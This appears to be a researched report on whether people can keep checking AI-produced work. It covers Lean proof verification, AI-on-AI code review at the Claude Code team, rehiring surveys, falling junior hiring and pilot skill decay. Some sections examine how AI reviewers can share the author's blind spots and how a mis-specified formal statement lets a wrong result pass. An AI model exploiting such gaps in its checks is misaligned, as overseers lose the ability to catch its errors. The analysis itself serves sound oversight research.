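After a smaller failure in December 2025 interrupted a service that shows cloud customers their costs, Amazon confirmed that it had made review by a colleague mandatory for access to live systems. The Financial Times had blamed AI for the failure, but Amazon blamed badly configured access permissions and presented the new rule as protection against mistakes made with any tool.

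Whatever its rules for the shopping site were, Amazon relied on people it still employed, not on recalled experts. If senior engineers must approve more changes, they have less time for each one. Amazon had announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts since October 2025, but Roytburg gives no evidence that the people who left would have caught these errors.

In November 2026 Microsoft's online office services went down for about a day, and the FAA stopped all departing flights in the United States for more than four hours. In *When nobody checks the work*, Roda notes that both failures began with a routine change and that nobody has linked either to AI. She still argues that organisations need enough people to review changes as fast as AI produces them.

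### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in Lean, which accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before.

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. Suppose a number is defined as even if it equals some whole number added to itself. The two even numbers can then be written as *k* + *k* and *m* + *m*, and the proof must show that their sum is also a whole number added to itself. That whole number is *k* + *m*, so the remaining step is to show that (*k* + *k*) + (*m* + *m*) equals (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*). A human reader would accept this at a glance, but Lean requires a rule of addition for each rearrangement of the terms. Authors can use automatic tools to fill in these small steps.

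In the proof assistant Lean, a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof against fixed logical rules, whether a person or an AI model found the steps. If the author leaves a gap, Lean marks the proof as incomplete. It can also list every assumption on which a theorem depends. Unless the kernel itself has a fault, it catches every invalid step.

In November 2026, AI solved two long-open problems with proofs that passed the proof checker Lean. On 24 November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, as the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). The conjecture concerns polyhedra (shapes with flat faces) in any number of dimensions. On an ordinary cube, which has six faces, a route of at most three edges joins any two corners. The conjecture held that the number of edges in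 the shortest route between corners never grows faster than some fixed power of the number of faces. The disproof shows that in high dimensions it can grow faster than any fixed power.

Earlier that month the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, using a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. The system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The conjecture is about formulas whose inputs are all 0 or 1. If such a formula is fairly simple and its value stays between 0 and 1 but still varies a good deal, then at least one input must substantially affect that value.

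### What Lean leaves to people

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and have no negatives, and by convention subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. The claim that *n* − 1 is less than *n* is therefore false in Lean when *n* is 0, although it is true in ordinary arithmetic.

Definitions carry the same risk. A formal version of the Hirsch conjecture has to define polyhedra, corners and routes. If the definition of a polyhedron accidentally allowed shapes with dents, an AI system might refute the formal statement with a shape that is irrelevant to the real conjecture, and Lean would accept the proof. Somebody who knows both the subject and Lean therefore has to read the definitions and the statement. This is usually far less work than reading the whole proof, so a few experts can audit a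 lot of mathematics.

People also have to work out what a result means. The simplex method, a standard way of finding the best solution to a planning problem, moves along the edges of a polyhedron from corner to corner. If some corners are many edges apart, no version of the method can always reach the best corner from an arbitrary starting corner in a few steps. This follows from the disproof, but a reader has to know about the simplex method to see it.

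The other proof needed a similar connection. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, who posed the conjecture, had already shown how it limits quantum computers. The chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" after reading a few parts of its input is a simple formula of the kind the conjecture describes. An ordinary computer can read the part with the largest effect on that chance, then repeat until little uncertainty remains. So for most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

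In *Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture proved!* (2026), Aaronson wrote that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. Lean had already verified it, but the experts could learn from reading it why the conjecture is true and whether the proof's method might solve other problems. AI may be able to help with that too, since a model that can find a proof can probably explain much of it.

Most software has no exact statement of what it should do to check it against. Osmani recommends three kinds of test for AI-written code. An end-to-end test runs the whole program as a user would. A property test tries many inputs to see whether a general rule holds, for example that nobody's deductions exceed their pay. A differential test compares the results of two versions of a program, as researchers did when AI translated old COBOL code. These tests cover only the inputs they try, and a person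 or another AI system has to decide which rules matter.

### Letting AI do the reviewing

The Claude Code team has gone further than most in replacing human reviewers. According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), the team aims to minimise human review time without increasing incidents or the number of changes it has to undo. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), by a developer who blogs as paddo, summarises the process. Claude first runs the tests, and a second copy reviews the change without seeing the first one's work. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each reported bug is real. A separate security review follows, and a classifier sorts changes by risk.

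Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team adopted more than doubled, while the share it later undid fell by more than 40 percent. If those figures were exactly double and 40 percent, the team would have undone about 20 percent more changes in total. Better models may explain some of the improvement, because code with fewer mistakes needs less correction however the team reviews it.

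AI reviewers also compare well with tired people. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that customers said many changes were skimmed instead of read carefully. At Anthropic, the share of changes that got substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent once AI reviewed nearly all of them. Anthropic sells this reviewer, and a comment can be a false alarm. But an AI system doesn't get bored by repeated reviews. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes one change that went through more than fifty rounds overnight.

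AI can closely match people's judgments of work when people can write down what counts as correct. Balepur and colleagues did the harder part by deciding on 15 rules for their students' games, then used Google's Gemini model to grade the games against them. On a sample of 20 games, its grades agreed almost perfectly with a human researcher's.

### Mistakes that author and reviewer share

A reviewer that resembles the author may overlook the same errors. Suppose AI-written code contains 100 errors and an AI reviewer normally finds 80 percent of errors. If the errors it misses are unrelated to the author's weaknesses, 20 remain. But if half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that both models share, the reviewer finds none of those 50 and 40 of the other 50, so 60 remain. Its detection rate is then 40 percent, although a test on ordinary errors would still have shown 80 percent.

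The blogger paddo looked for such errors in their own records. In 51 cases, a different model, perhaps from another company, had reviewed a change that Claude had already passed, and it found a serious bug in 29 of them. That proportion is high, but the changes may have been unusually difficult. A second review by Claude might also have found some of the bugs, since any reviewer misses things on a first pass. To show that Claude has particular blind spots, paddo would have needed to compare the other model's reviews with second reviews by Claude.

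Even taken at face value, the result does not show that the second reviewer has to be a person, because another AI model found the bugs. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation can likewise do without a human reserve if it has a second independent check. Lean is the clearest example of such a check, because its kernel applies fixed rules and has not learned from the same text as the AI that wrote the proof. Two AI models trained on much the same code are less independent, even if different companies made them.

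An outdated wiki could mislead any model that consults it. A person who had worked on the system might know better, though an engineer at Amazon believed the outdated advice. People add an independent check only if they know something the AI does not, and they may lose that knowledge if they learn about the system mainly from AI.

Counting the changes a team undoes can also miss shared mistakes, because the team undoes only the mistakes it finds. Boeing's union raised a similar doubt about the records behind the inspection cuts. Claude Code's many users can report faults, so its team will probably hear about errors that break something visible. The team may learn much later about a security weakness that no user notices.

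According to InfoQ, nobody has a complete picture of how Claude Code works, and the team does not think anyone needs one. Before AI, large programs were often too big for any one programmer to understand, but somebody had usually written each part and could be asked about it. The team has kept the rule "You land it, you own it", which makes whoever adopts a change responsible for it. But at the accounting firm, legal responsibility did not make people check work that always looked right.

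The team could find out what human review still adds by having experienced engineers read a random sample of changes that only Claude had reviewed, and counting the serious errors they find. The engineers would need enough time to read the code properly, and the team could run the test only while it still employed people able to find such errors.

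## Workforce data on rehiring and junior jobs

In the first ten months of 2026, American employers announced 121,401 job cuts that they attributed to AI, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025 (Hong, 2026, *‘AI rebounding’*). Surveys from the same year suggest that many employers soon wanted some of those workers back, but none of the surveys measured recall itself. Payroll records suggest a slower problem, with companies hiring fewer of the young people who would normally become the next experts.

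### What the rehiring surveys counted

Nobody keeps a reliable national count of American workers whom employers replaced with AI and later took back. The Washington Times (2026) explains that companies usually make such cuts as part of wider restructuring, so it is hard to tell which cuts AI caused. The available figures come mostly from firms that sell services to employers. SHL sells tests of job candidates and staff, Robert Half is a recruitment agency, and Careerminds and Orgvue sell workforce-planning tools. All four stand to gain if employers believe they have been cutting jobs carelessly.

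| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHL, June–July 2026 | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK | People who said AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them back | 16% (19.1% of the Americans) |
| Careerminds, February 2026 | 600 HR leaders who had made layoffs in the past year | Refilled roles, among companies with AI-led layoffs | 35.6% refilled more than half, and 32.7% refilled 25–50% |
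| Robert Half, July 2026 | US hiring managers whose organisations had cut positions because of AI | Organisations that reinstated the same or similar roles | 32% |
| Orgvue, September 2025 | 300 US HR managers | Organisations that cut jobs expecting savings from AI, then rehired staff | 32% |

SHL's 19.1 percent is a share of all the Americans surveyed, including those who had not been replaced, although the headline of Hong's Fortune article describes it as nearly 20 percent of "U.S. workers replaced by AI". Taken literally, the figure is implausibly high, because 19.1 percent of the roughly 160 million U.S. workers would be about 30 million people. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which compiled the job-cut figures, counted about 176,000 cuts attributed to AI from January 2025 to October 2026. Its count leaves out cuts that employers did not announce or did not blame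 on AI, but those would have to be more than 99 percent of all AI cuts to match SHL's figure. Some respondents probably counted a change of duties as being replaced.

SmarterArticles (2026), in *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You*, a blog post on the survey, points out that SHL's sample contained only people with jobs. It therefore missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another. The post also reports that workers aged 18 to 24 were the most likely, at 24 percent, to say that an employer had replaced them and asked them back, though few people of that age can be veteran experts.

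Careerminds' figures suggest that more than two-thirds of companies with AI-led layoffs refilled at least a quarter of the roles, about twice the share of managers in Robert Half's survey who reported reinstating any. The two firms surveyed different groups and worded their questions differently, and the large gap suggests that both choices strongly affect the answers. CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* reports that only 2.1 percent of companies in the Careerminds survey waited more than a year to rehire, and interprets this as a sign of how quickly skill gaps became evident. But Careerminds surveyed HR leaders who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months, so few of them could have waited longer than a year.

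Robert Half's figure has a similar problem to SHL's, because it is unclear which employers it covers. Hong and IBISWorld's *The Doorman Fallacy* both report that 32 percent of managers whose organisations had cut roles because of AI later reinstated roles. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* says that "3 in 10 employers" cut positions after adopting AI and later restored them, which reads like a share of all employers. The narrower version is easier to believe. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, only 14 percent of respondents to a global survey in 2026 said that AI had reduced their workforce over the previous year. If 14 percent of employers made cuts and 32 percent of those reinstated roles, about 4.5 percent of all employers did both. The true share may be somewhat higher, because an employer that cut roles and promptly refilled them might have told McKinsey that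 AI had not reduced its workforce.

*"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (Axios, 2025) reports that the workplace software company Visier examined data covering 2.4 million employees and found that companies were rehiring laid-off staff more often. These records are better evidence than people's recollections because they count workers who actually returned to a former employer. However, they don't show that AI played any part in the workers' leaving, and Visier's Andrea Derler called AI a "very convenient explanation for layoffs".

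### Refilled roles and recalled experts

A company can count as rehiring in the Careerminds survey without recalling anyone. Suppose it replaces ten payroll clerks with software, then hires six school-leavers to answer employees' questions about their payslips. If it told Careerminds that these were the old roles, it would be among the companies that refilled more than half of the roles they had cut, even though none of the original clerks had come back and nobody was checking the software.

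The Careerminds survey asked about roles, but it is often reported as if it had asked about the people who were laid off. A heading on Careerminds' own page refers to organisations rehiring "laid-off employees", and the Washington Times wrote that 35.6 percent of companies had rehired more than half of "those fired because of AI". Neither claim follows from the data, because a company can fill an old role with a new person.

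The research firm Forrester expects companies to reverse half of the layoffs they attribute to AI, but to move the jobs offshore or pay much less for them, according to TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*. In that case, most of the people hired would not be the ones who left. A company trying to save money also has good reason to hire someone other than its former workers. SHL found that 51 percent of those asked back wanted a substantial pay rise first, and 42 percent wanted written guarantees of job security.

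Even when the same person comes back, it may be for different work. In *We laid him off. Then we hired him back* (Colacurcio, 2026), the chief executive of Syndio, a software company, describes laying off a labour economist in May 2026 and rehiring him in August after he applied for a newly created role. Colacurcio regretted undervaluing his experience, but she did not rehire him to correct a machine's mistakes.

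Robert Half asked managers why they had reinstated roles, and let them give several reasons. Of these managers, 38 percent said the work needed more human oversight and quality control than they had expected, and 40 percent said it needed institutional knowledge that AI could not replace. But 39 percent cited higher business demand, which would have created jobs even if the AI had worked perfectly. Since 32 percent of organisations that cut jobs because of AI reinstated roles, and 38 percent of those cited oversight, about 12 percent seem to have restored some jobs partly to check the AI's work. HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* reports similar results from Robert Half's survey of 1,365 hiring managers in Canada, where 34 percent of employers that had cut jobs reinstated them, and 38 percent of those cited oversight.

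That 12 percent is probably an upper limit on recall in these organisations, since some of the people hired for oversight must have been new. It doesn't include organisations that needed their former experts but never asked them back. According to HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*, a third of HR leaders in the Careerminds survey said they had lost critical skills through layoffs, and more than a quarter said their remaining staff could not fill the gaps.

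### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

One of the best-known reversals was in customer service. The Swedish payments company Klarna relied heavily on chatbots, then began recruiting people again in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had gone too far. A spokesperson told Hong that Klarna needed people "for complex, sensitive cases" and had directly hired a "small number" of them.

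Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. A trade union challenged the decision, saying calls were increasing. In August the bank apologised, said it had not considered everything relevant to the business, and offered to let the employees keep their jobs. Many of them had not yet left, so the bank was cancelling a cut rather than rehiring.

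In both companies, people took back the job of talking to customers, which AI was doing badly, but this is different from auditing AI's work. A customer who gets a useless answer usually knows it and calls again, so the company can discover the problem without an expert. The accounting firm's missing entries went unnoticed for much longer because nobody who saw the reports knew what should have been in them.

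### Why quiet successes are hard to find

A company that automates a job successfully has no reason to announce that it did not need to rehire anyone. Suppose 100 payroll offices install new software, and it works in 80 of them. In ten, it makes errors that employees notice, and the offices bring back retired clerks. In the other ten, it makes errors that nobody notices. Reporters will write about the ten offices that rehired clerks, and a reader who knows only those stories will conclude that automating payroll is a mistake, although it succeeded in most offices.

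The same imaginary count also includes ten failures that never made the news. Press coverage therefore exaggerates how often automation leads to recall, and it may also obscure how often automation goes wrong. The Ford, Boeing and Canadian government cases show in detail what recall involves, but not how often it is needed.

Surveys only partly reduce this problem, because most of them begin with employers that have made cuts. Even among these employers, many cuts succeeded. In the Careerminds survey, 21.4 percent of HR leaders said that AI had fully replaced the roles with no operational problems, and another 66.1 percent said it had replaced some of them successfully. Nearly a third of the American organisations spent more on rehiring than they had saved. For the rest, rehiring fits the view that recall is a temporary cost.

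Many other employers never cut jobs because of AI. Gartner, a research firm, found that only 20 percent of 321 customer-service leaders had reduced headcount because of AI, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026). Two-thirds of McKinsey's respondents reported little or no change in total employment. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents had expected AI to reduce it, but a year later only 14 percent reported a reduction. The HR managers Orgvue surveyed attributed most job cuts to the economy (43 percent) or restructuring (31 percent), according to TechIntelPro.

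Forecasts add to the confusion when people quote them as findings. Tilo (2026), in *AI rebounding will cost more*, reported a Gartner forecast for 2029 that employers will need to rehire 30 percent of the workers they displace with AI. The figure is a prediction, not a count of workers already rehired. If the forecast proves right, the other 70 percent will not be rehired.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

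The people a company might recall in 2045 are starting their careers now. The most detailed evidence on them comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by three Stanford University economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million Americans, to track a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. Software development and bookkeeping are among the most exposed.

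Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three groups grew by about 10 percent. The exposed occupations therefore had about 89 young workers for every 110 they would have had by keeping pace with the others, a shortfall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report as 19 percent. The same calculation gave 15 percent in July 2025, so the gap has widened since then.

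Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 percent, so there is no sign of mass replacement. The gap among young workers arose because employers hired fewer of them into exposed jobs. Young workers were no more likely to leave those jobs than other jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on requests to its Claude models, which separates requests to carry out a task from requests for help with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, but not in those where they mostly asked for help. Jobs that depend on tacit knowledge grew faster for experienced workers. The researchers measured tacit knowledge only roughly, from the work experience and on-the-job training that an occupation requires. Still,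 the pattern suggests that employers value know-how gained by practice while hiring fewer people who could begin to acquire it.

In Robert Half's survey, 35 percent of hiring managers said they were emphasizing experienced staff over beginners. An American interviewee in education and training told S&P Global that companies were using AI where they would once have hired a young person, and that "we'll lose those skills" in a few years.

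### Interest rates, education and the pandemic

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates make companies hire less, and a hiring freeze hurts new graduates most because they don't already have jobs. If the occupations most exposed to AI are also the most sensitive to interest rates, AI might have had little to do with the fall in junior jobs.

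Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explained the fall in young people's employment, using estimates of how strongly each occupation had responded to earlier rate changes. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth before adjusting for interest rates, and by 17.8 points after. The test is imperfect because the estimates predate 2020 and mainly reflect industries that make goods, but the gap also kept growing after interest rates had stopped rising. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations made little difference, and adjusting for remote work reduced the fall only to between 15 and 17 points.

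Education makes a much larger difference. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the fall to 9.1 points, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work left a fall of 8.0 points, which could be due to chance. If graduate jobs are doing badly because AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. If they are doing badly for some other reason, such as the disruption of education during the pandemic, the unadjusted figure overstates AI's effect.

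The pandemic also distorts the starting point. Young people's jobs in exposed occupations gained about 13 points on other jobs in 2020 and have since lost about 30. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 took these jobs below their position before the pandemic, so a return to normal does not explain the whole decline.

ADP's customers are not typical of the whole economy, and the contrast is weaker in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed jobs fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points in the ADP sample, but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The confidence interval for the smaller figure runs from a 5.5-point loss to a 1.1-point gain. Some of the discrepancy may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights responses. Nearly all of the discrepancy is in education, health and public administration.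 The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. Those industries employ many of the programmers and accountants who might later audit AI's work.

In a summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists call their results descriptive and say that the data alone can't establish how much AI contributed. They also found that comparisons within firms depend more on the choice of method than they did in earlier versions of the paper.

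### Junior hiring at companies that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared companies instead of occupations. They used LinkedIn profiles of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms from 2015 to 2025, together with almost 200 million job advertisements. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one advertisement for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up only 3.7 percent of firms but had about 16 percent of the jobs.

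Hosseini and Lichtinger, two Harvard economists, then compared how employment changed at adopters and at other firms. Junior employment followed parallel paths in the two groups from 2015 to 2022, but began to diverge in the first quarter of 2023. After six quarters, it was about 9 percent lower at adopters than if it had followed the same path as at other firms. Senior employment did not diverge in this way. To rule out causes that affected everyone at a firm equally, they also compared junior with senior staff inside the same firm, and again found a drop of about 9 percent.

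Here too the cause was slower hiring. Juniors at adopting firms became less likely to leave and slightly more likely to be promoted. Adopters also dropped AI-exposed tasks from their advertisements for junior jobs, but did not noticeably shift senior staff's tasks to juniors. A trainee at one of these firms would therefore have less routine work to learn from, without getting more advanced work in its place. That adds to the problem that Shen and Tamkin found among programmers who let an assistant write their code.

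Junior hiring fell suspiciously fast, given that the AI models of early 2023 could not do much of a junior analyst's job. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring in anticipation of what AI would soon do. If they expected too much, the fall could be temporary. The Washington Times quotes the head of a job search engine who had seen a surge of companies advertising junior jobs much like those they had eliminated 6 to 12 months earlier. But AI has improved greatly since 2023, so the same expectations may be reasonable now.

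Firms that adopt AI differ from others in size and in many other ways. Hosseini and Lichtinger checked whether junior employment at adopting firms had been unusually sensitive to interest rates and found no evidence that it had. Their method misses firms whose employees use chatbots without an official project, which would tend to make the measured effect too small.

The pattern is similar in Sweden. According to ProMarket, employers there with high exposure to AI hired fewer people aged 22 to 25, while the change in departures was only about a quarter as large. Swedish rules restrict dismissals and generally require employers to dismiss the newest staff first, so it is easier to reduce staff by not hiring.

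Other studies give a more mixed picture. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which updates the ADP figures monthly, cites work by Johnston and Makridis in which American industries more exposed to AI gained jobs up to 2024. It also cites the economist Tucker, who found that exposed industries hired fewer young people after ChatGPT's release but saw signs that some of the decline had started earlier. In Denmark, the economists Humlum and Vestergaard matched workers' reports of chatbot use to payroll records up to 2024 and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. These studies mostly cover an earlier period, when AI was weaker, than the ADP data, which run to June 2026. Johnston and Makridis also measured employment across whole sectors, where a fall confined to people under 26 would barely change the total. Even so, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that his warnings about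 the rapid loss of entry-level office jobs had not come true, according to HRD.

There is fairly strong evidence that American companies are hiring fewer beginners in office jobs exposed to AI, but weaker evidence that AI is the main reason. For audit capacity, the size of the decline matters more than its cause, because someone who was not hired as an accountant in 2024 will not have ten years of experience in 2034, whether the cause was AI or interest rates. Counting every missing hire as a lost expert would overstate the loss, however, because many young people in these jobs were never going to become experts, and some who missed out may enter the profession later.

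### A hypothetical profession of 1,000 experts

A made-up example shows how long a cut in training can take to affect the number of experts. A profession has 1,000 experts, 4 percent of whom leave each year, and training a new one takes ten years. It has been taking on 40 trainees a year, all of whom qualify, which is enough to replace the experts who leave. Employers then cut the intake to 20 a year.

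For the next ten years nothing happens to the number of experts, because the people who qualify in those years started training before the cut. The first small group qualifies in year 11. From then on, each year's number is 96 percent of the previous year's plus 20:

| Year after the cut | Experts | New experts that year | Experts leaving that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 40 | 40 |
| 11 | 980 | 20 | 40 |
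| 15 | 908 | 20 | 37 |
| 20 | 832 | 20 | 34 |
| 30 | 721 | 20 | 29 |

The decline slows as the profession shrinks, because 4 percent of a smaller number is fewer people. The profession would eventually level off at 500 people, when 20 leave and 20 arrive.

During the first ten years, the figures managers normally check are all reassuring. The number of experts and their average experience hold steady, and the company saves the wages of up to 200 trainees. Experts still catch the AI's errors. The only warning is the drop in trainees, which a manager who expects AI to replace the experts will see as a saving. The real data look much like these early years, with senior employment holding up while junior hiring falls.

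Once the shortage is visible, it is too late to prevent most of it. If the profession restores the full intake in year 12, as soon as the number of experts drops to 980, those trainees don't qualify until year 22. Until then only 20 people a year join, and the number of experts falls to about 820. Recovering half of that loss takes another 17 years.

Halving the intake is a severe assumption. If intake fell by 19 percent, the size of the gap in the ADP data, the profession would still have about 936 experts in year 20 and 894 in year 30. The example also holds the amount of checking constant. If AI's output doubled by year 30, each of the 721 experts would have nearly three times as much to check as before. If AI became so reliable that half as many experts were enough, 721 would be more than sufficient. Better AI tutors might also shorten the ten years of training. AI is changing too fast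 for anyone to know whether people will still be checking its work in thirty years, so the example shows the delay better than it predicts a shortage.

Retired experts can fill the gap only for a while, because they come from the same shrinking profession. If everyone who leaves retires and could usefully return for five years, the 40 people who leave each year at first make a pool of 200 recent retirees. The pool stays at 200 through year 11, then falls along with the workforce, to about 175 in year 20 and 150 in year 30.

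Later retirees may also be less useful. Someone who retires in year 5 did most of her work before AI took it over, but a person retiring in year 30 may have spent most of her career approving what AI produced, so her skills could have faded before she left.

Large layoffs can hide this for a few years by adding to the pool of people available for recall. If the profession dismissed 200 of its experts in year 1, the pool would roughly double, and any employer that needed help would find it easily. By year 6, those 200 would be past their five useful years, and the profession would also lack the trainees who might have replaced them.

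## Keeping people able to check: pilot practice and the EU AI Act

An American airline may not use a pilot who has made fewer than three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will require the people who oversee certain AI systems to be competent, but it does not specify how much practice they need. Either kind of rule could help a profession that is training fewer experts, but only if it covers the skills people use to check automated work.

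### Three takeoffs and landings

The 90-day rule appears in *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. It applies separately to each type of aircraft, and a pilot can meet it in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the deadline must make three takeoffs and landings supervised by a check pilot. One takeoff must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and one landing must follow a radio-guided approach in the poorest conditions the airline is authorised for. The check pilot can ask for more manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is proficient.

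According to FLYING Magazine's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, relief pilots on international flights routinely use a simulator to get back into compliance with the recency rule. Many domestic pilots did the same during the pandemic.

The rule counts takeoffs and landings but does not explicitly require the pilot to fly them by hand. The equivalent rule for charter flights, eCFR's *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications*, does require the pilot to have been the "sole manipulator of the flight controls". In October 2026 the FAA proposed criteria for an automated takeoff system on an Embraer jet, apparently the first such system for commercial passenger jets, as Daleo (2026) reported in *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*. If the FAA counted automated takeoffs towards the required three, a pilot could soon meet that part of the first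 rule without flying a takeoff by hand.

Binding rules also require airlines to train pilots in some hand-flown manoeuvres, such as recovering from a bounced landing. For ordinary flights, the FAA only offers advice. Its *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines encourage pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and possibly whole flights, when weather, traffic and the crew's condition allow. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them.

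Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…* describes the FAA alerts on manual flying that preceded the guidance in 2013 and 2017. Aviation Week's *FAA Plans To Build On Flight Path Management Guidance* reports that an FAA official called the guidance a first edition that the agency would expand. The FAA lists the 2022 version as active.

### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

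Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested what pilots could still do without automation. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots volunteered to spend about five hours in a NASA simulator. They averaged 17,844 hours of flying experience, 73 percent of it in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft's progress along it.

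In the first tests, the pilots flew by hand, both with a *flight director*, a display that shows which control movements to make, and with only the basic instruments. All 16 had thoroughly learned to fly without the flight director, but only two still practised it even sometimes. They mostly flew well anyway. During arrivals, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases with either method, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that chance could explain.

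The pilots had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. They strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases when using the flight director and an automatic throttle, but in only 2 of 32 without the flight director. Mixing manual and automatic control may therefore have been harder than flying by hand alone.

The pilots did worse at navigation. Without the computer, they had to find their way using radio beacons, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, but seven misjudged where to give up an approach if they could not see the runway, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the permitted height. Only one pilot avoided every serious error. Most remembered how to work the equipment but lost track of where they were or what they had to do next.

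Finally, the researchers introduced three instrument faults, having secretly switched off the system that would normally warn of them.

| Fault | Noticed something wrong | Compared other instruments | Found the cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
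| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

Nearly all the pilots noticed the faults, but many struggled to explain them or act in time. During the airspeed fault, half the pilots set off the stall warning no more than twice before they resolved the problem. The others set it off between 4 and 13 times.

An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes during normal flying whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20 percent of the time when the computer was navigating and 5 percent when they navigated by beacons. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30 percent of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their navigation skills if they follow closely what the computer is doing. The correlation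 might also mean that some pilots are less attentive whether or not a computer is navigating.

The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown without automation, and nobody had tested these 16 earlier in their careers, so it shows which skills were weak but not how much the pilots had lost. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study that provides better evidence of forgetting. Its researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and their other mental skills had deteriorated significantly.

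### Whether required practice works

The 16 pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year and presumably met the 90-day rule, yet nearly all of them made serious navigation errors. The three takeoffs and landings the rule requires may keep a pilot able to do both, but they do not seem to preserve the skill of navigating without a computer.

Training may not preserve the skill of diagnosing faults either. Seven of the pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three faults no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. The FAA likewise warns that many hand-flown exercises are so well known that they may not measure a pilot's real skill. It recommends adding unexpected exercises, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out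 with no flight director, automatic thrust or help from air traffic control.

The FAA's guidance also cites newer accident and incident reports in which pilots made errors in manual flight during unusual events because of weak thinking skills. These reports agree with the simulator results, but they cover flights that went wrong, so they do not show how many pilots with equally little practice coped.

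Nobody seems to have tested whether a 90-day limit works better than a 60-day or 180-day one. That would be difficult to test in the United States, because every airline pilot is under the same rule. There is good evidence that unused skills fade, but little evidence about how much practice prevents it. Airlines could find out more by giving surprise exercises to pilots who have recently done different amounts of hand-flying.

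If auditors are like pilots, they should practice diagnosing problems as well as routine operations. A payroll clerk who enters ten simple payslips every month may stay quick with the forms but forget how to trace an underpayment to its cause.

### Competent overseers

The EU AI Act divides its duties between *providers*, who develop AI systems, and *deployers*, who use them. Most of its oversight duties concern *high-risk* systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems for specified uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Others are parts of products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

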